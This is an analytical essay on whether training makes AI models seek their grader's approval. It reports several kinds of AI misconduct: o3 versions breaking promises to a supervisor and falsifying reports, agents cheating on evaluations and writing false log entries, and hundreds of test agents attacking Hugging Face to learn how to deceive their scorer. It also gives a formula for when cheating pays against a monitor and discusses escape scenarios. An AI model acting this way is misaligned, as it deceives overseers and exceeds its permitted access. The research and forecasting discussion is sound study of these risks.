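An earlier version of the experiment failed because it described only one party's preference. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership would want to comply. Giving two parties conflicting preferences ruled out that explanation for the model's behaviour.

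The team applied the method to four stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using versions that had received no safety training. They made 36 altered copies at each stage and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the copies sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. This suggests that the later versions were not just absorbing documents better, since that should have widened all of these gaps.

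Højmark and colleagues then replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and it then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. An early version of o3 broke the promise in 40 percent of runs after training on documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 24 percent after documents about a grader that rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The choice of documents therefore changed the late version's odds of breaking the promise by a factor of

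(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68,

compared with about 2 for the early version. Each percentage comes from roughly 300 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not teach it to lie. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying, even though they also described company leaders who wanted the task finished. A second experiment, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

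To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually did, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that this model's training had not worked well. Still, the result suggests that the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at measuring how strongly the model favours the grader in absolute terms.

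The o3 results alone don't show which part of the training was responsible. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks in a way that rewarded cheating, and these provided more direct evidence. Testing models trained this way is about as close as anyone can come to deliberately infecting a healthy subject to see whether a virus causes disease. On one style of code, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the OpenAI model and from 2 to 15 in Kimi.

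In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce it, or the invented documents may not have worked on that model. Højmark and colleagues had warned that the second possibility would make a negative result on a new model hard to interpret. The original claim is only that training *can* have this effect, so the Olmo result does not refute it, but it does rule out any confident statement that reinforcement learning always has it.

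### Why a score might take over

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during training. Training works somewhat like natural selection, in that habits that tend to appear in high-scoring answers become more common. The framework is meant to let researchers use measurements to test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. One such argument, a hypothesis from *Physics of RL*, is that more varied tasks make a model more likely to start working out what the grader rewards.

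A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a developer divides T rounds of training equally among N kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gains an amount s in each round where it helps, or sT ÷ N in total. Working out what the grader wants gains a smaller amount g, but in every round, which makes gT. The general strategy gains more when

gT > sT ÷ N, or N > s ÷ g.

If a trick specific to one kind of task is 20 times as effective there as a general strategy, the general strategy still wins once there are more than 20 kinds of task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, grader-seeking became dominant when the tasks were varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start.

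However, honest work also helps on every kind of task. The calculation explains why grader-seeking would beat narrow tricks, but grader-seeking beats honest work only where graders reward bad work or fail to reward good work. Better graders should therefore weaken the pressure toward grader-seeking, though it is hard to build a grader that never errs on tasks its designers can barely do themselves.

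Theory also suggests that training can spread a trait without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to track how traits spread in small models. In its simplest simulation, an unrewarded trait became more common because it tended to accompany rewarded actions. Grader-seeking in o3 might have spread in the same way, alongside a skill that raised the score. Training would still have produced it, so the claim would still hold, but a developer who wanted to remove it would need to know whether training had rewarded it directly.

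### Counting the cheats

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which AI agents misbehaved. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and METR left out some of the cheating attempts it found there, so the collection is not a measure of how often agents cheat.

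Government testers have also found cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. All five models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The American standards agency, NIST, used software to search old test records for successful cheating and had people confirm each case it found. NIST warned that the software could have missed other cases and that the counts are not absolute measures of any model's behaviour.

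These findings show that cheating is common among the models outsiders have tested, but they are much weaker evidence about motive. A model may have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all. A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous, because a model that recognises a test for cheating might behave well only in such tests. The experiment with identical copies is therefore better evidence for the claim about graders than any count of cheating.

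### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a set of cybersecurity tests that launched tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By July 11, about 700 of these agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

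The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. The test's designers had included some impossible tasks by accident, because it is hard to know in advance whether a software flaw can be exploited. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they expected the scorer to also read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. So they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

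METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents expected, so hundreds of agents had attacked another company largely because they were wrong about how a grader would judge them. Højmark and colleagues measured something very similar in the laboratory, where models changed their behaviour to suit a grader that existed only in invented documents.

Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. This fits less well with the idea that each agent cared only about its own score, although the agents might have been imitating examples of human cooperation, which are common in the text they learned from.

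Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains how training could encourage such behaviour. Suppose a model earns a reward R for completing a task and pays a penalty P if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. Let h be its chance of success by honest means, c its chance by cheating and d the chance of detection. Cheating pays on average when

cR − dP > hR, or d < (c − h) × R ÷ P.

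If the penalty is five times the reward and cheating works 60 percent of the time, a model with a 50 percent chance of honest success gains from cheating only if the monitor catches fewer than 2 percent of violations. When the task is impossible, the threshold rises to 12 percent. A monitor that catches 5 percent would therefore discourage cheating on the first task but not on the impossible one. Baum's analysis is theoretical and cannot establish that OpenAI's training had these incentives, but it gives a reason to expect cheating on impossible tasks in particular.

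The three researchers in METR's investigation, one of them from Redwood, had unusual access for outsiders. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 full records of what individual agents did and wrote. That was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7 percent of the records they examined contained false entries made by the recorded agents, all on a small scale.

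OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important without an explicit note. It also admitted that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid deterring companies from inviting investigators. These conditions are a reason to be cautious about the report's tone and omissions, but they give little reason to doubt its central facts, which embarrassed OpenAI.

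### What the UN panel made of it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single topic, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on September 21, 2026. The brief describes the break-in as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. No person directed the agents' individual steps. The brief covers May to July, a longer period than METR did, and includes the agents' compromise of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

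The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The panel adds that the end of this attack is not evidence that people will keep control of more capable agents. METR's timeline supports that caution, because the attack subsided after many of the agents stopped running on July 12, and METR could not find out why so many had stopped at once.

The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The incident does not support the press release's conclusion that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." If OpenAI neglected basic precautions,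 we can learn little from the break-in about how well those precautions work when a company takes them.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel should have made the neglect its main subject. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, leaving them no legitimate way to reach it and enforcing the rules weakly. They want governments to rely on corporate liability, which does not require anyone to accept a disputed story about catastrophe.

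They also object to the panel's language. The brief explains that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. But it then says that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group, which attributes a motive to them. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning reflects what is plausible given its training and situation, and is not a report from a humanlike mind.

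Their complaint about language is fair, but the two readings are more compatible than they suggest. Poor isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. Tucker and colleagues attribute the attack to a fixed goal that the agents had no legitimate way to reach, which is close to the panel's own account of how training goes wrong. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the episode mainly as a security issue and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A company facing lawsuits might prefer to blame its models, but that also reflects on OpenAI because it trained them.

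The remaining dispute is mostly about who should pay and which remedy should come first. It depends on a factual question, which is whether strict isolation would be enough if the training stayed the same. METR has proposed investigations that would help answer this question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether a developer's planned remedies address the cause.

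### A warning from Nim

The most thorough criticism of this field appeared a year before the break-in. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on "scheming," in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which later reported cheating by AI systems in all its tests, so they were not hostile to the subject.

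Some researchers compare experiments on AI misbehaviour to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers thought she had invented a phrase. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to talk with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

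Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming, which they say rely on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models in human terms that the results do not justify. In a well-known example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using the site and did the browsing.

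They also ask whether sinister cover stories make some results seem more alarming than they are. Experimenters have told a model both to finish its tasks at all costs and to let itself be shut down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

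Højmark and colleagues (2026) meet most of these objections. They stated a hypothesis, defined grader-seeking by what a model does when its information about the grader changes, and included comparisons in which they expected no effect. They label their transcripts as cherry-picked, and their main result does not depend on them. Their cover story, about quotation marks, is about as dull as the one about the dessert. They write of a model's "beliefs," but they use the word for something they manipulated and measured.

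Their honesty experiments are more exposed to the criticism, because the task was contrived to force a choice between keeping a promise and succeeding. By contrast, nobody designed the July tests in METR's report to provoke an attack on another company, and METR counted messages as well as quoting them. But METR had no control group, and its report describes agents as expressing "great excitement." The cheating rates are counts rather than anecdotes, but they cannot identify a cause without an experiment. Apollo's framework supplies some of the missing theory. The UN brief's language is the most open to criticism, despite its disclaimer.

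Summerfield and colleagues also worry that a small, close-knit community produces most of this work, and that remains true of the 2026 research. Alexander Meinke is an author of both the grader experiment and Apollo's framework. Redwood Research trained the two cheating models, had a researcher on METR's investigation and contributed an author to the framework. This overlap makes the lines of evidence less independent of one another. The failed replication on Olmo is valuable partly because it came from outside this community.

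### The 1988 lines of evidence, applied to AI

The case that HIV causes AIDS combined several kinds of evidence. The table uses the same kinds to assess the claim about graders and a much larger claim that people often link to it.

| Line of evidence | Training can lead models to seek their grader's approval against others' wishes | Future systems will escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | Good: the tendency grew during o3's training | None: the systems do not exist yet |
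| Association | Weak: cheating is common, but its motive is unclear | Indirect: greater capability can help agents evade safeguards |
| Comparison group | Strong: identical copies behaved differently after opposite documents | None |
| Accidental exposure | Moderate: agents with impossible tasks usually began the cheating | Weak: agents crossed a boundary when they found a way |
| Effect of removing the cause | Weak: researchers have reduced only minor bad habits | None |

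Frozen blood samples established that HIV had reached San Francisco before AIDS did. Saved versions of o3 from different stages of its training also show an order of events. The early version barely responded to what it had learned about the grader, while the late version responded strongly. But this is one training run of one model, and many other things about o3 changed during training. Future systems have no sequence of events to examine yet.

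The association between HIV and AIDS was the weakest part of the evidence that HIV causes AIDS, and the rates at which AI systems cheat are no stronger as evidence of why they cheat. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide their actions. That trend does not justify predicting that they will escape, because safeguards may improve too, and the trend does not show whether capabilities or safeguards will improve faster.

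The AI experiment had better comparison groups than any available to the 1988 committee. The San Francisco men with and without HIV differed in many ways, whereas the copies of o3 started out identical and differed only in the documents they had learned from. Redwood's cheating models allow another comparison, between the same model with and without a particular kind of training. However, researchers cannot make comparison groups for AI systems that have not been built.

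Transfusions had exposed patients to HIV regardless of how they lived, and OpenAI's agents received broken tasks in a similarly haphazard way. To make full use of this natural experiment, investigators would compare how often agents with broken tasks and agents with solvable ones looked for ways to cheat. The incident is relevant to escape because it shows that current agents will sometimes cross a boundary they recognise. However, METR describes agents that were trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to stay beyond human control, and the attack was over within days.

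An essay by one of the investigators, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. METR's findings provide good support for calling it a major warning shot, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast.

Removing the cause, first through blood screening and later through drugs, finally made the HIV case so strong. The equivalent for AI would be to change how a model is rewarded and see the grader-seeking disappear. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a modest version of this test. Its equation, borrowed from population genetics, correctly predicted whether changes in the reward would make an unwanted habit grow or shrink. However, the habits included excessive formatting, which a model gains nothing by hiding, so the result is weaker evidence about behavior that a model might conceal.

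Grader-seeking may be harder to remove. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader will earn the same score as an honest one, so training has nothing to correct. Baum adds that a model that can distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to obey the rules only during safety training.

A panel could already endorse the claim about graders if the claim named the models. The panel could state that grader-seeking appeared in o3 after reinforcement learning and before any safety training, that rewarding cheating increased grader-seeking in two other models, and that a test on Olmo found no effect, but not how common the trait is in the products people use. A panel could not endorse the claim about escape, partly because of the word "will." It would have to know that every future safeguard would fail, while the claim about graders needs only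 some well-documented cases.

### Subjects that experimenters can copy

AIDS researchers waited years to see what happened to infected people, and they could not ethically infect anyone. AI researchers can make hundreds of copies of the same model, expose them to different amounts of a suspected cause and run each copy 300 times in an afternoon. They can also return to an earlier stage of training and train the model differently from there. If they release the model, other people can check the result, as vigji did while a student on a training course.

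With such freedom, they should be able to settle causal questions about a given model faster than epidemiologists settled the cause of AIDS, but the answers apply only to that model. By the time Højmark and colleagues published their results on o3, OpenAI was already testing agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that was the main driver of the break-in. A later model may have had better graders, more varied training or new safety training, and some of those changes could increase grader-seeking while others reduce it.

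Unlike an HIV antibody test, which works whether or not the patient knows about it, the experiment on graders works only if a model absorbs the invented documents and does not recognise them as planted. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign of such recognition, but they doubt that the method will stay reliable as models improve. To keep its finding current, a panel would have to ask companies to repeat the experiment on each new model, and to check each time on a model with a known aim that the method still worked.

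## Claims about future catastrophe: surveys, forecasts and structured debates

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A panel could not check this warning by counting cases, the way the 1988 committee did with AIDS, because AI has never caused a loss of control on the scale Christiano meant and the systems people fear most do not exist yet. Charney's climate group had not seen carbon dioxide double either, but it could calculate the effect from physics. A probability of AI catastrophe has to come from people's judgement, and well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

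### How far apart the experts are

The most widely quoted numbers come from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, who explains in its *FAQ* that she has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of those she contacted, all of whom had published at leading conferences and in journals. Grace and her colleagues asked in several ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, according to DailyAI.

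Headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, a reading that Scientific American criticised in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The estimate certainly depends on how the question is worded. A question about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI had a median answer of 10 percent. A question that allowed any AI-related cause had a median of only 5 percent, although it covered more ways for the same catastrophe to happen. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves.

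*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The institute wanted to know whether argument would bring people's views closer together. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They exchanged arguments from June to October, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the experts still saw far more danger from AI than the superforecasters did.

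The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a "concerned" camp of experts and a "skeptical" camp made up mostly of superforecasters. The camps worked together to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Neither camp moved much toward the other, and they expected the answers to their best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them.

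The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and the public. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

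| Study | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% to 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Concerned camp | AI causes extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% |
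| Adversarial collaboration | Skeptical camp | AI causes extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% |

The 2022 tournament also included LEAP's less extreme event, and its experts gave the event a median probability of 12 percent. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave it less than half that, after four years in which AI advanced much faster than most people expected. A panel's median depends partly on who its members are, and since these were different experts, the choice of experts may well have mattered more than anything that happened in between.

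The definition of catastrophe can matter even more. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. They counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and at the 2025 rate, Americans would report roughly that much in cybercrime losses to the FBI over five years. LEAP's experts, using a different definition, gave catastrophe a 0.3 percent chance by 2030. A minister who read both results in the same week could think that experts had become much more or less worried.

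The people who run a survey can misread its results. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of one LEAP result after readers complained, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but had treated their answers as probabilities of each pace. A panellist who was sure that a quarter of the panel would call progress "rapid" might have answered 25 percent while thinking that rapid progress was almost impossible.

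### A record of expecting too little

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and most have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 percent by September.

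AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that carry a $1 million prize each, earlier than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in Grace's survey expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. LEAP's experts gave it a 60 percent chance by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters, human and AI, gave it a 5 percent chance of happening that year. Todd reports that AI apparently solved one of the problems in September, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, passed the Lean community's checks in November.

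Todd had long argued that AI was moving fast, and he chose the examples in his article, which are mostly about benchmarks and revenue. He notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far. The 2022 tournament provides a check on his conclusion because its organisers chose the questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent.

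Even forecasters with a reputation for extreme views have underestimated AI. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

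METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive of their models. The forecasters now all expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down.

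It was reasonable for them to change their forecast, but policymakers should notice how quickly it changed and how much it depends on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up for Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

LEAP's experts have moved far less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, nine months after their first rating. About 74 percent of them stayed within a point of their earlier answer, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Even a change of less than a point can be substantial on this scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The median expert thought the panel would probably agree one day that AGI had arrived, and expected this in 2050. Lifland and colleagues give a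 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

### From speed to danger

People who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have underestimated how dangerous it would be. LEAP's experts linked the two in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Their median forecast was a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work. An expert who gave both forecasts and then became convinced that progress was rapid should have ended up near 10 percent.

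But those figures do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five. A race between governments could be a confounder, making AI development both faster and more dangerous. Alexander calls this kind of problem a known flaw in conditional forecasts, in which forecasters predict one event on the assumption that another happens.

The institute also tested more directly whether good forecasters see more danger, and found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. This is weak evidence, because only a few of those questions concerned AI. The experts worried more about AI than the superforecasters did and were less surprised by its progress, but this may not be a good reason to trust them more. Perhaps experts just expect a lot from the technology they study, which happened to be right for AI. The experts were more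 wrong than the superforecasters about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50.

A catastrophe would also depend on how governments and companies respond, which the best AI forecasters have predicted poorly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points to a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo imagined the years to 2026. Most of his technical predictions held up, including chatbots and then agents, while most of his political and cultural ones did not. Some of LEAP's forecasters expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything kills a tenth of humanity. That forecast is about politics, so it cannot be tested with a benchmark such as FrontierMath.

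So the errors about speed count against sceptics who were relaxed because powerful AI seemed decades away, but they count little against those who expect powerful AI soon and think people will keep it under control.

### What the disagreement is evidence of

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think the lack of expert consensus is itself a warning. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine works. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them for the research behind modern AI, dismisses the danger.

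In most fields, they say, such immaturity is reassuring. Physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies train their systems without understanding how they work inside, so the systems can be made more powerful while experts still disagree.

The last step is good and removes an easy reason for comfort, but the first is weaker. Experts in mature fields often agree about how something works and disagree about what will happen next. In 1988, for example, AIDS researchers were sure that HIV caused the disease but unsure how the epidemic would develop. Disagreement also does not establish that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, as they acknowledge. An immature field could overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it.

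Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement because forecasters have neither past cases nor a tested theory to draw on. Insurers have past cases, and astronomers estimating the chance of an asteroid strike have a tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of their skill with very unlikely events.

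A calculation shows how bad this last problem is. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, another gives 0.1 percent, and each spreads the risk evenly over 74 years. Their probabilities for ten years without a catastrophe are

0.8^(10/74) ≈ 0.970 and 0.999^(10/74) ≈ 0.9999.

A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.03, which is too little to choose between the two forecasters. If a catastrophe did happen, the answer would come too late to be useful.

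Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not use such a number in a cost-benefit analysis as if it came from an insurer. But that does not justify acting as if the number were zero, which is also an estimate and has no better basis.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author worries a good deal about AI, defends part of their case. The author compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because strict rules protect people from biased judges. Loosening the rules for AI would also loosen them for everyone else, and the author expects "vaccine bans and other destructive crackpottery" sooner than sensible AI laws. Mbeki's government shows what can happen when officials weigh the science for themselves. But the author also thinks these strict standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed," because AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. Scientists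 took roughly 80 years to reach anything like a consensus after Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth.

### Who has to prove what

When experts are this divided, what happens by default matters a lot. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

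The 1988 committee had to show that HIV was dangerous, whereas the Statement would require developers to convince scientists that superintelligence was safe. A split among experts would therefore keep the ban in place, but it would let companies continue under a rule that allowed development until scientists agreed it was dangerous. A panel that accurately reported the split would support whichever rule was already in force.

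There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on developers. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and an error with superintelligence might be impossible to reverse. But a drug company can first test a medicine on a few volunteers. Researchers could not test a superintelligence that nobody may build, and results from weaker systems may not carry over, as the experiments on o3 and Olmo suggest. A ban with this condition might therefore never end. Some signatories would probably be content with that, but then the promise of a scientific test would make little difference. The Statement also does not specify whose agreement counts or how broad it must be, so a government could choose its own panel, as Mbeki did.

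In a later and more modest appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could sign this as easily as someone who puts it at 50, because developing the tools does not commit anyone to using them. The tools would still cost money, and a government might misuse them, but scientists would not have to agree about superintelligence before work on them began.

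### Two camps, at 0.1 and 20 percent

Imagine a panel on which half the members put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent and the other half at 20 percent, close to the two camps in the adversarial collaboration. The ordinary average is

(0.1% + 20%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%.

Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean, which stops the larger number from dominating:

√(0.1% × 20%) ≈ 1.4%.

The choice of formula for combining the panel's estimates changes the result by a factor of seven, and nobody on the panel believes either result. The median is no more reliable. On a panel of 21 with 11 sceptics, it is 0.1 percent, but replacing one sceptic with a worrier raises it to 20 percent. A government that received only one of these figures would not learn that its advisers disagreed by a factor of 200, or why.

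The panel would do better to look for a crux, ideally something that will be visible by a fixed date. There is a mathematical limit on how useful a crux can be. Let C be a catastrophe and E some event the panel might observe first. A consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

P(C) = P(E) × P(C if E) + P(not E) × P(C if not E).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(C if E) is at most P(C) ÷ P(E). A sceptic who gives C a 0.1 percent chance and E a 25 percent chance can therefore rise to at most 0.4 percent if E happens. For E to raise that estimate to 10 percent, the sceptic must have given E at most a 1 percent chance. An event that both camps consider fairly likely would still leave the sceptics with a low estimate, which helps to explain why the adversarial collaboration found no question that would close much of the gap.

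The same limit applies to some of LEAP's questions. The median expert gives a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70 percent. Governments should take that seriously, but such an event would be weak evidence about which group is right about extinction. A panel needs events that one camp expects and the other considers nearly impossible.

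Suppose the panel chose to ask whether, by the end of 2028, independent investigators will confirm that AI agents copied themselves to outside computers without instructions and kept running for 30 days while their developer tried to stop them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not have counted, because it subsided within days. The following numbers, which are invented but consistent, show how the camps might answer.

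| | Sceptical camp | Concerned camp |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe today | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of such an escape by the end of 2028 | 1% | 75% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 9% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does not | 0.01% | 5% |

The camps are now about 20 percentage points apart. The gap would shrink to 16 points if an escape occurred and to 5 if none did. The second row is also a bet that one camp will clearly lose within a few years, and each camp would already have said publicly what it would then believe. The panel would have to settle the wording and name the investigators in advance, or the losers could argue that the event had not happened.

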